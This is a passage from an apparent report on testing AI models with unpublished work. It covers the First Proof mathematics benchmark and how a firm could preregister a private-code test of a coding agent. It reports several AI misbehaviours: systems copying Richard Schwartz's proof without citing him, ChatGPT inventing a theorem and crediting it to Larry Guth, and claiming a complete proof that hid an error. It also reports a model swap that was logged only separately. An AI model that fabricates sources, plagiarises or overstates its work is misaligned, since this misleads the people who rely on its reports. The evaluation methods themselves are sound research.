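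The open format also made it hard to tell what the AI systems had done alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) estimates that an unreleased model probably solved at least five of the ten problems. The company had also thought its answer to Question 2 was likely correct until it read the official commentary. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to clarify proofs after experts had commented, and for some questions picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation.

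The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, and that the organisers found some of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to check.

### June: the organisers run the test

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter procedure. Contributors agreed not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention. In February, the organisers could only switch off training on their chats, which Google still kept for 3 days and OpenAI for 30.

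Each contributor also preregistered a statement describing what was new in the human proof, how the proof worked and how hard the problem was. Readers could then compare an AI system's proof with a description written before anyone had seen that proof.

In April, the organisers screened the candidate problems by giving them to ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 for up to 30 minutes. They discarded one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result, and another because an AI search found a reference that gave a quick answer. None of these models solved any of the ten problems the organisers kept.

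The organisers then ran four systems themselves. Each system received all ten problems at once on a fresh cloud computer and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no human help. Referees saw the proofs under random animal names. They rated each proof as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass.

| System | Team | Flawless | Minor revisions | Passes | Cost |
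|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 2 | 4 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | UCLA | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 0 | 1 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system. ProofCouncil and Moonshot are harnesses that mainly use ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. Momus's score may be too low, because its developers found signs that technical faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

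Other accounts give slightly different totals. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, credits ProofCouncil with solving six problems. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports "six or seven" for ProofCouncil and four to five for ChatGPT. In October, the organisers said ProofCouncil's nine correct answers were two more than in the previous round, which implies seven in that earlier round.

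The published decisions add up to six for ProofCouncil and five for ChatGPT. Howlett attributes the ranges to some answers being on the edge of "minor revisions". Under the grading rules, a flaw was minor if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without needing anyone to review the correction, and referees can reasonably disagree about that.

ProofCouncil's seventh pass is probably Problem 6, for which it returned nothing because OpenAI's service kept producing errors. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned a flawless rating, since ChatGPT's proof was flawless and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. ProofCouncil actually passed six problems, though seven is a reasonable guess at how many it could have passed without the errors.

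### Problem 2 and the paper Möbius band

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at its ends. A short, wide strip is hard to twist this way. In 1977, Halpern and Weaver conjectured that the strip must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide for the paper to bend smoothly without passing through itself. Richard Schwartz worked on the conjecture on and off for about four years and published a proof in 2025.

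For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a strip of flat triangles that have to change shape. Each triangle's edge on the border gets shorter, and its other two get longer. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit. Schwartz's 2025 theorem doesn't cover this case because it is about paper that keeps its shape, but a solver can adapt the proof.

In his preregistered statement, Schwartz wrote that an AI system would have to either come up with its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it. He expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years. He would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his.

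None of the systems produced one. ProofCouncil, Moonshot and ChatGPT all passed, and all three had translated Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and reused his terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and his labels B, T, D and H without citing him. Moonshot used the same labels and cited two older works on the subject, but not his. The first half of ChatGPT's proof followed his paper, but ChatGPT cited him only as background for the second half. The organisers said that a human who submitted such work would have been accused of plagiarism.

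Momus failed because it applied Schwartz's theorem directly to the new triangles, which suggests that the other systems did real work in adapting the proof. ProofCouncil also surprised the referees with a construction from six triangles in the second half. But the central idea came from a published paper, so it would have been accurate but misleading to report that three AI systems had solved an unpublished research problem.

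The systems could download papers during the test, so the copied wording could have come from their training data or from a download. The organisers published the systems' logs, which outsiders can search for a download of the paper.

### Proofs that took a different route

The June round also produced arguments that the contributors had not thought of. The best example is Problem 5, which concerns an equation for heat spreading along a rod. Random noise disturbs the rod, and an extra push acts only where the temperature is exactly zero. The task is to determine whether the system can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour.

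The contributors needed four to five weeks to prove that it can't. They said in their statement that the sudden push made the equation too irregular for several classical methods. ProofCouncil first proved an estimate that controlled the push, and then one of those methods worked. It also proved a stronger intermediate result than the human proof had. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's proof essentially flawless.

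The other three systems failed on Problem 5. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof but cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (a weaker condition that allows rare exceptions). The referees said a non-expert would have trouble spotting this mistake. Someone who tried the problem privately and judged the answer alone could easily have reported a success.

Problem 3 involves coins whose weights add up to 1, each with the same probability *p* of landing heads. For which values of *p* is the total weight of the heads at least *p* with probability at least *p*, whatever the weights? The contributors connected this question to an old, partly solved conjecture about sums and used the connection to prove that the statement holds for every *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

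ProofCouncil missed that connection. It showed that the statement fails for every *p* between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved it for fractions such as 1/5 and 2/7. The result for fractions like 2/7 (2 divided by a whole number) appears to be new. The contributors suspect that the statement is true for every *p* up to 1/3, so neither they nor ProofCouncil fully answered the question. The referees still passed the proof, so a pass did not always mean a complete solution.

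Problem 9 was to interpret certain coefficients as counts of objects. Three systems found interpretations that differed from each other and from the human one, though the referees thought them a little unnatural. ChatGPT's proof clearly used earlier work by John Lentfer, one of the problem's contributors, without citing it.

All of these proofs were built from known tools, as most human proofs are. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett in February, "Nothing in math is totally without precedent". ProofCouncil's proof for Problem 5 is much better evidence of wide generalization than the translated proofs for Problem 2, because the experts who knew the literature best had considered the same classical methods and thought they would not work.

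### Which problems were hard for AI?

Several contributors said how much human effort their problem took or would take. The systems' results hardly follow these estimates.

| Problem | Human effort | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
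| 10, von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random heat equation | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from the published literature, in either subject or ideas. Problem 4, which came from an unpublished paper by Larry Guth, is a good example. The systems made little progress with it. ChatGPT invented a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to one of Guth's papers and deduced the answer from it.

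Two other problems fit less well with the idea that AI systems do better on problems close to published work. Problem 10's contributor had already co-written a published proof of the corresponding result for groups, a simpler kind of mathematical object, yet no system passed, although two had a workable strategy. Problem 6's contributors said that little had been written on the subject and that their argument was rather novel, but Moonshot and ChatGPT both gave essentially flawless proofs. Distance from the literature probably matters, but it is hard to say how much from ten problems.

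### October: penalties for wrong proofs

In June, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof, although an expert needs a long time to read one. In October, referees scored each answer's correctness from −1 to 1. *From Solvers to Research* explains that a wrong proof could score below zero, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero. The organisers counted 0.5 or more as correct. Referees also gave separate scores for exposition and for attribution, where Problem 2 had exposed a failing.

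First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five systems and their models. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a paper about another mathematical harness, gives their scores.

| System | Main model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with models from three companies | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
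| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege, a harness from Anthropic, declined to answer five of the ten problems and got three of the other five right. In a score out of ten, a refusal counts the same as a wrong proof, but a mathematician who has to check the answers would much prefer the refusal. Every answer from Humanize, which uses an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, contained major errors.

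MerLean scored lower than GPT-6 Astra alone, even though it uses that model. ProofCouncil scored higher, but according to First Proof (2026) it cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra. All three could search the web during the test, so their scores reflect anything they found there.

The citations had improved since June but were still poor. Referees found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and in seven of ProofCouncil's. At most four of GPT-6 Astra's answers were therefore both correct and adequately cited.

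### How precise are scores out of ten?

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval works badly with ten problems. For nine correct answers it gives a range of 71% to 109%. The Wilson interval avoids impossible values. For a success rate *p* on *n* problems, with *z* = 1.96, it is

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ).

This gives roughly 60–98% for ProofCouncil's nine out of ten and 40–89% for GPT-6 Astra's seven. The ranges overlap a good deal. Both systems had the same problems, which makes the comparison fairer, but they may have differed on as few as two, with ProofCouncil ahead on both. If two equally good systems differed on two problems, one would be ahead on both half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

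The improvement since June is uncertain for the same reason. OpenAI's entry went from five correct answers to seven, a difference of less than one standard error. *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. Models almost certainly improved at mathematics between June and October, but most of the evidence for that comes from other sources.

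### What the scores are estimates of

Even a precise score would apply only to problems chosen in the same way, and the organisers did not try to pick typical research questions. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes from a contributor's point of view how the group prepared about 20 questions for the June round and checked whether current models could already solve them. One contributor found that a current model could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably.

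Screening out problems that ordinary models can already solve lowers the scores of stronger systems. Suppose mathematicians bring 20 problems, and ordinary models solve ten of them. The organisers keep the other ten, and a stronger system solves six. It scores 60%, but it could probably have solved 16 of the original 20, or 80%.

Other rules raise the scores. Every problem already had a human solution of a few pages, so the systems could work on the assumption that an answer was within reach. Working mathematicians often don't know this about their own questions. Abouzaid and colleagues also point out that most of the important work in research goes into finding the right question and developing the ideas needed to answer it, which First Proof does not test. The scores therefore probably underestimate performance on the easier questions in a mathematician's week and overestimate it on the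 harder ones.

GPT-6 Astra's other results show how much the choice of problems matters. *FrontierMath Erdős* tested the model on 68 unsolved problems, which a mathematician had selected from 652 for their interest and difficulty. The model solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. That test also required a computer-checked proof in Lean, which First Proof did not.

*Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead samples conjectures at random from recent papers. A model's score on the sample estimates how it would do on the whole collection, but because the conjectures are public, they offer less protection against contamination than unpublished ones would.

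### Laboratories' own tests

AI companies sometimes build private or recent tests for the same reason that First Proof uses unpublished problems. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old vulnerabilities might have affected such results, so it built an internal version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026.

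These vulnerabilities were newer than the model's stated knowledge cutoff, but OpenAI was still collecting some training data in August, so the dates alone don't rule out exposure. Outsiders can't search that data for the test items, and they can't check how OpenAI chose the vulnerabilities unless it releases the internal test.

It also matters who can see a private test. When *First Proof* appeared in February, all but 12 example problems in the original FrontierMath benchmark were private. But OpenAI, whose models were among those tested, had funded the benchmark and had access to some of the problems and solutions.

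First Proof publishes its problems, human and AI solutions, referee reports, costs, logs and harness code, so an outside expert can reread a proof and disagree with the referees. But the expert can't inspect the commercial models' training data, and has to take the contributors' word that nothing leaked beforehand.

Once the organisers publish the problems, they can no longer use them to test models on unpublished work. They estimate that a typical mathematician comes up with only a few suitable questions a year. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes a harness called Ansatz, which attempted the June problems in September, three months after the solutions had gone online. Its developers report ten passes out of ten, counting nine full solutions and a partial answer to Problem 3.

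Ansatz had no web access, but its model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was newer than the ones tested in June and may have been trained on the solutions. The developers also let Ansatz work on two problems past the original time limit, stepped in once to make it reconsider its approach, and graded its results by their own criterion. Any of these differences could have helped Ansatz beat ProofCouncil's six passes, and its total of ten doesn't show how much each contributed.

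## How can an owner run a preregistered test on private work?

First Proof relied on about 30 referees, but one of its most useful features takes little effort to copy. An owner of private work can fix the rules of the test before seeing any results. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021), a researcher who preregisters a study enters the hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a site such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted, which adds a time stamp. The researcher then follows the plan and reports any departures from it.

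Preregistration is common in medicine and psychology. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to a 1970s parapsychology journal whose editor wanted more rigorous experiments. Research on language was slower to adopt it. When van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the field's main archive, they found only four papers that mentioned preregistration.

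Suppose the invoicing firm keeps its payment rules in an unpublished library, which includes the `settle` function. The firm wants to know whether a coding agent does as well on this library as on public code.

### The claim and the jobs

"The agent can handle our library" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which jobs the agent can do or how often it succeeds. A better claim is that the agent, given the library's files, completes a smaller share of maintenance jobs on this library than of comparable jobs on public projects. The firm might define a maintenance job as any change its programmers made in the past two years that came with tests and altered no more than 200 lines. The result then wouldn't apply to larger redesigns.

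The firm should list every job that fits the definition and let a program draw the sample at random. The firm can show that it didn't keep redrawing until it liked the sample by seeding the random generator with a number nobody controls, such as a lottery result from a date named in advance. For each job, the agent gets the project as it stood before the programmers made their change. The firm has to remove the later history, which contains the answer.

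The definition of success can matter as much as the choice of jobs. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) give an example from earlier work on how widely social media posts spread. Researchers who predict whether a post will get at least ten reposts can report an accuracy close to 100%, because so few posts reach ten. If they predict the number of reposts from the same data, they explain only about 35% of the variation. "Passes the existing tests" and "a maintainer would accept the change" could also give very different scores, so the firm should register one of them as its main measure.

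### Before the first run

The firm next records who has held copies of the library and which of the exposure routes described earlier could apply. It also searches for similar public code and grades each job by how close its nearest match is. It should finish this search before running the agent, because someone who knows that the agent solved a job may look harder, or less hard, for a public version of it.

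The firm will also need to try out its set-up, since a mistake in the harness could ruin the test. Hofman and colleagues allow for this with two registrations. Researchers register the question, data and measures before they build anything, and the finished method just before the final test. The firm could register its claim and its rule for drawing jobs, practise on ten jobs that it excludes from the draw, and then register the exact set-up.

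Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form on a small prediction problem. Five saw clear value in it. But when the researchers asked what they would do about a disappointing final score, three of the six described adjusting the model and using the test data again. The firm will be tempted to do the same if the agent fails 12 of the first 20 jobs and somebody thinks of a better prompt.

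### Freezing the set-up

Small choices in how a test is run can produce a result by themselves. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, asked models to sort 100 peer reviews from 2020 into human-written and AI-written. All were presumably human-written, since they predate public chatbots. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled none as AI-written when it received them one at a time, and 13% when it received them in batches of ten. A researcher who wanted to find AI-written reviews could have tried both and reported only the batched result.

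Thomas and colleagues adapted the AsPredicted form for tests of language models. The table shows how the firm might fill in a similar one.

| Item | What the firm might register |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and settings, and what happens if the provider withdraws it |
| Prompt | The full text, the same for every job, with no follow-up messages |
| Tools | The harness version, file access and a test runner, but no web search or stored memory |
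| Attempts | One per job, with a limit of two hours and $20 |
| Broken runs | One rerun after a service outage; running out of time counts as a failure |
| Refusals | A failure in the main score, with a second score that includes any backup model's answers |
| Main measure | The share of jobs where both graders accept the solution |
| Analysis | The comparison, the statistical test and the number of jobs |

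Without rules for broken runs and refusals, a firm could improve its score by dropping awkward cases. The preregistration for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) keeps every item in the denominator, even if the scoring program can't read the model's answer.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes storing the scoring rules in a version-control system before collecting any data. If the researchers later found a flaw in the rules, they left the original file in place so readers could see which rules had applied to each run. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), another preregistered study, discloses that the researchers had already seen two of one model's scores when they registered.

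Thomas and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which the owner registers everything and then uses the first eligible model released afterwards. Nobody can tune a prompt to that model in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. They tried this on the peer reviews and on a second task, in which models judged which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. Of the set-ups that had produced a false result on one model, 73.9% did not produce one on the next model in the peer-review task, and 72.7% did not in the calorie task.

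Luck probably explains some of this. In the food task, the researchers counted a false result whenever a model chose the later day in at least 53 of 100 cases, and random guessing would reach that threshold almost a third of the time. But a good procedure should stop lucky results as well as tuned ones. The wait for a new model was also short, with a median of 10.3 days for someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026.

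This rule has a drawback for private work, because a newer model usually has newer training data. If the firm's programmers practised with the library in personal accounts that allow training, the newer model could have learned from those conversations. The firm can reduce this risk by limiting the draw to jobs its programmers finished after the newer model's training data ended.

### Controls

A score on the private library means little without a comparison. The main control is a set of public jobs from many projects, matched to the private ones in the ways described earlier. The public jobs should be old enough for the model to have trained on them, because the firm wants to know how much that training helps.

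In a second control, the agent repeats some of the private jobs without the manual or any example calls to the library. In a third, the agent gets all the usual material, but with the library's functions and files renamed. The firm needs to rerun its own tests after renaming to check that the code still works.

The firm should run all versions in a random order. If it ran the public jobs in October and the private ones in November, a change the provider made between the two runs could look like an effect of privacy.

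The firm should also register what each result would mean, for instance by adapting the earlier table of likely explanations. If it decides this after seeing the result, it can explain away almost any outcome.

### How many jobs does the test need?

Suppose the agent completes 60% of the public jobs, and the firm wants to be able to detect a fall to 45% on the private ones. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The second figure is the test's power. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of jobs needed in each group is roughly

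*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / ( *p*₁ − *p*₂ )².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Here this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170,

or 340 jobs in all. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the firm would need about 384 in each group.

Showing that there is no gap takes even more jobs. If the agent completed 60% of the jobs in both groups of 170, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −10 to +10 percentage points. Narrowing that to ±5 points would take about 740 jobs per group.

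The firm can often manage with fewer jobs when the agent attempts the same ones under two conditions, as in the renaming test. An easy job is then easy in both versions, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. The usual method for such pairs, McNemar's test, uses only the jobs where the two outcomes differ. If *D* is the share of such jobs and *d* is the overall fall, the firm needs about

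*n* = ( 1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *d*²) )² / *d*².

Suppose the agent succeeds only with the original names on 20% of the jobs, and only with the new names on 5%. Then *D* is 0.25, *d* is 0.15 and *n* is about 85. The firm would need about 85 jobs, each run twice, instead of 340 separate ones.

The firm needs fewer jobs when the two outcomes are more strongly correlated. If they were independent, *D* would be 0.51 and the firm would need about 175 jobs. Pairing each private job with a similar public one therefore helps only if the jobs match closely enough for one outcome to predict the other.

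Every extra comparison increases the risk of a false positive. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* allows for this by dividing the 5% significance level by its 15 comparisons. If the firm did the same for three comparisons, it would need about 227 jobs per group instead of 170. It could avoid most of that increase by naming the public–private comparison as the main one and treating the others as exploratory.

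Many owners don't have 170 suitable jobs. A firm with 40 can still register a test and report the result. If the agent completed 24 of them, the 95% interval for its completion rate would run from about 45% to 74%. That might be enough to decide whether to buy the product, but not to measure a gap with public code.

### Committing to the files

The firm doesn't want to publish its jobs, but readers need a way to check that it didn't change them after seeing the results. It can use a hash function, a program that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string under a modern function such as SHA-256.

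Before the test, the firm puts the jobs, the reference answers and a long random number into one file and publishes the file's hash. Later it reveals the file, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) lists the two properties it needs. It must be hiding, meaning the published string reveals nothing about the contents, and binding, meaning the owner can't later produce different contents that match it. The random number keeps the contents hidden. If the firm committed only to a list of ten passes and failures, a stranger could hash all 1,024 possible lists and see which one matched.

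*Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* is an example of this. The researchers registered their plan with OSF on 3 November 2026, kept it private temporarily, and recorded the file's SHA-256 hash.

If the hash matches, the firm hasn't altered the file since publishing the string. A match doesn't show that the jobs were unexposed, because a contractor might have uploaded the whole library a year earlier. It also doesn't show that this was the only test. The firm could have committed to five sets of jobs and revealed only the one that suited it, or run everything in secret before publishing the hash. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration can't prevent such fraud, but they argue that more openness makes it harder.

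### Zero data retention and Claude Fable 5

The firm should run the test under zero data retention if it can, especially if it hopes to reuse the jobs on later models. In 2026, doing so became harder for some of the most capable models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and required every user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. That month, deeplearning.ai's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reported that some evaluators had withheld proprietary prompts because of this rule. It names only the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning puzzles. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Vals AI, which has both public and proprietary tests, did publish scores.

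When Vals AI and others tested Fable 5, Anthropic's safety filters intercepted some prompts. Fable 5 then either refused them or was replaced by the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Vals AI included Opus 4.8's answers to the refused questions, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 only in a separate log entry. A firm whose library handles encryption or passwords might trigger such filters too, so it should decide in advance how to count refusals and check the logs to see which model did each job.

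Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it has the rule because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, none of its staff can read the stored data. A few approved reviewers can in cases such as a safety flag, and the system logs each access. The company also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Storage therefore mainly adds a risk of leaks and mistakes. ARC Prize has more to lose from those than a firm testing one product, because it reuses the same private puzzles to test successive models.

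The rules have since changed. InfoQ (2026) reported that on 12 June Anthropic, citing a US export control directive, had Amazon's cloud service withdraw access to Fable 5 for all users. The model later became available again. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that on 1 September Anthropic announced Fable 5.1, along with a system that Anthropic says protects customers as well as zero retention would. The system lets a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated checks can still examine it. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August.

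Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else. On Amazon's services, the exemption lasts until 31 December 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost of Amazon's launch notice. If Anthropic accepts a firm as eligible, the firm would seem to qualify when testing its own library, because this is internal use. It is less clear whether an organisation that tests models for the public would qualify.

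ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists Fable 5 at 89.2% on its second set of puzzles and Fable 5.2 at 93.8%, so the June dispute no longer stands as reported. ARC Prize requires zero retention from every provider whose models it tests this way, so it presumably reached an agreement with Anthropic, though the page doesn't give the terms.

Even with such agreements, ARC Prize accepts that some of its puzzles may leak over time. It watches the gap between scores on its public and private puzzles, since a narrowing gap could mean that the private ones have leaked. The firm could do the same if it repeats its test every year.

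### Grading and reporting

Because the test uses past jobs, the firm already has a human solution to each one. It can mix some of these with the agent's solutions, put them all in the same format, and give them to graders who don't know which are which. The graders shouldn't have written or reviewed the original changes, or they may recognise them.

The human solutions show how strict the graders are. If the graders accept 60% of the agent's work and 98% of the programmers', the agent is well behind the programmers. If they accept only 70% of the programmers' work, the agent is much closer to the programmers' level, and some of the jobs may be badly described. The firm can also ask graders to guess who wrote each solution. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed, and the firm should report that.

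If the firm used a language model as a grader to save time, the model would need blinding too. In a pilot study for *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026), models acting as judges changed some of their scores after the researchers revealed identities. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers who use such judges to report how well the graders agree.

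A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ ),

where *p*ₒ is how often two graders agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each accepts 60% of solutions, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%. Two graders who agree on 85% of solutions then have a kappa of about 0.69. The researchers behind *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* had registered a target of at least 0.7 for one of their measures, missed it and reported the miss.

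The final report should list every registered job, including those where a run broke down, with its outcome, its cost and any departure from the plan. If the firm can't describe the jobs publicly, it can list each one by number, with a general type ("change to a payment rule") and the closest public match it found.

### Checking the result without publishing the work

A commitment lets readers check the files only if the owner eventually reveals them, and many owners never will. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) describes how an auditor could check a private test by seeing only part of it. The owner commits to each task separately, the auditor picks some at random, and the owner reveals only those.

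If a share *a* of the tasks are sound, the chance that *k* randomly chosen tasks are all sound is about *aᵏ*. If 95% of the tasks are sound, the chance that all 100 tasks in an audit are sound is 0.6%, so a clean audit of that size is good evidence that at least 95% of the tasks are sound. The firm may not want to open 100 jobs for inspection. A clean audit of 30 supports only the claim that at least about 90% are sound, since 0.9³⁰ is roughly 4%.

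The owner could still show the auditor good tasks and run the test on others, so the auditor also has to confirm that the test used the committed files. The simplest way to do this is for the auditor to run the whole test, but then someone outside the firm sees everything.

Running the test in a secure hardware enclave reduces how much the parties have to trust one another. An enclave is a protected part of a computer. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a hash of the software running in it. The model's developer and the test's owner can each check that signature before sending anything in. The third option is encrypted computation, in which the two sides exchange scrambled data and learn only the result.

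Rajore and colleagues measured the cost of all three. The figures below are for Llama 2, a small model from 2023, on a test with 5,153 items.

| Method | What the parties rely on | Time per item | Data sent in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party | The third party's honesty | 0.053 seconds | 26 GB |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker and the cloud company not colluding | 0.054 seconds | 26 GB |
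| Encrypted computation | The cryptography, and both sides following the procedure | 12.3 seconds | 199,000 GB |

Secure hardware added about 1% to the running time, while encrypted computation took about 230 times as long. The researchers timed encrypted computation on samples of 100 tokens. A coding agent can easily process a million tokens on one job, which would take about 34 hours with encryption at the measured speed, even with a model as small as the one tested. Encrypted computation is therefore impractical for the firm's test for now.

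In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced the first use of secure hardware for a proprietary model of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's class. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how two outside groups tested the model inside an enclave on Google's cloud. The groups were AVERI, a research institute that used unpublished prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. Neither group could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which made the software that coordinated the test. A similar trial in 2024 used only GPT-2, a much older model, and five rows of data.

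Trask and colleagues, citing the chip maker NVIDIA, put the computing overhead at under 5%. The legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The evaluators still had to trust Google to a large extent, because they couldn't inspect some of the proprietary code that ran the model, and Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signature. The prompts were about harmful content, not software. The largest models would need many linked machines.

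An enclave could also help the firm prove its score to readers. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design in which the enclave hashes the model's input and output, adds a time stamp from an outside authority and signs the record. If the firm's test worked this way, readers could confirm, without seeing any of the jobs, that the score came from the ones the firm had committed to.

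### Pooling many owners' tests

Even a perfect test of one library gives little information about private code in general. Suppose results within a firm are correlated at *ρ* = 0.05, as in the earlier example about repositories. By the same formula, 200 jobs from one firm give about as much information about private code as 18 independent jobs, while ten jobs from each of 20 firms give about as much as 138.

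A shared registry could collect such tests. Each owner would register a test and receive a number for it before running it, and the registry would later list the result. Owners could still abandon a test that went badly, but readers would see a numbered entry with no result. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* proposes a system in which evaluators commit to blind scores on a blockchain, a public record that is hard to alter, and reveal them later. The registry could use the same kind of record to stop anyone from quietly deleting an entry.

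No registry of this kind seems to exist for private code. TRUCE comes with software for running private tests and posting the scores on a public leaderboard. In medicine, MLCommons's MedPerf lets hospitals and other institutions test AI models on patient data without handing over the data. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* that MedPerf can now run on secure hardware, which also protects the model's code. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use private data and hopes to base voluntary standards on them.

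The pooled result from a registry would still apply mainly to firms like those that joined. Firms that are proud of their code, or that already use AI heavily, might be more willing to register.

### Is it worth the trouble?

Søgaard and colleagues present the case against preregistration as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic warns that the forms would start simple and grow more complex as people added requirements. He also sees less need for early feedback on a plan, because experiments on language models are easier and much faster to run than clinical trials. In van Miltenburg and colleagues' experience, though, preregistration adds little work to a project.

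The firm will probably spend less time on the preregistration form than on grading. If two graders each spend half an hour on each of 340 solutions, grading takes 340 hours. That is hard to justify for choosing between two subscriptions, where a random draw of 20 jobs with a written scoring rule would be enough. Søgaard and colleagues would similarly reserve preregistration for research where a false result could do serious harm, such as work on tools for legal or medical decisions.

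Their sceptic also points out that a researcher can easily look at the data first, see which of two ideas has failed, and register only the other one. Waiting for the next model only partly prevents this, because a firm that has already tried its jobs on older models knows which ones agents can do and could write its definition of a job to favour them. An auditor could ask the firm to justify any odd limits in that definition. If the owner is willing to invent jobs or hide copies of the library, only an outsider with access to the firm's records would have much chance of finding out.

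Another objection is that registration discourages open-ended work. Researchers often learn most from patterns they didn't expect, and might stop looking for them if only registered findings counted. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would leave exploratory studies unregistered and label them as such. The programmer who notices that an agent keeps getting pallet refunds wrong doesn't need to have predicted the error, but she should test the agent on a new sample of jobs before claiming to know how often it happens.
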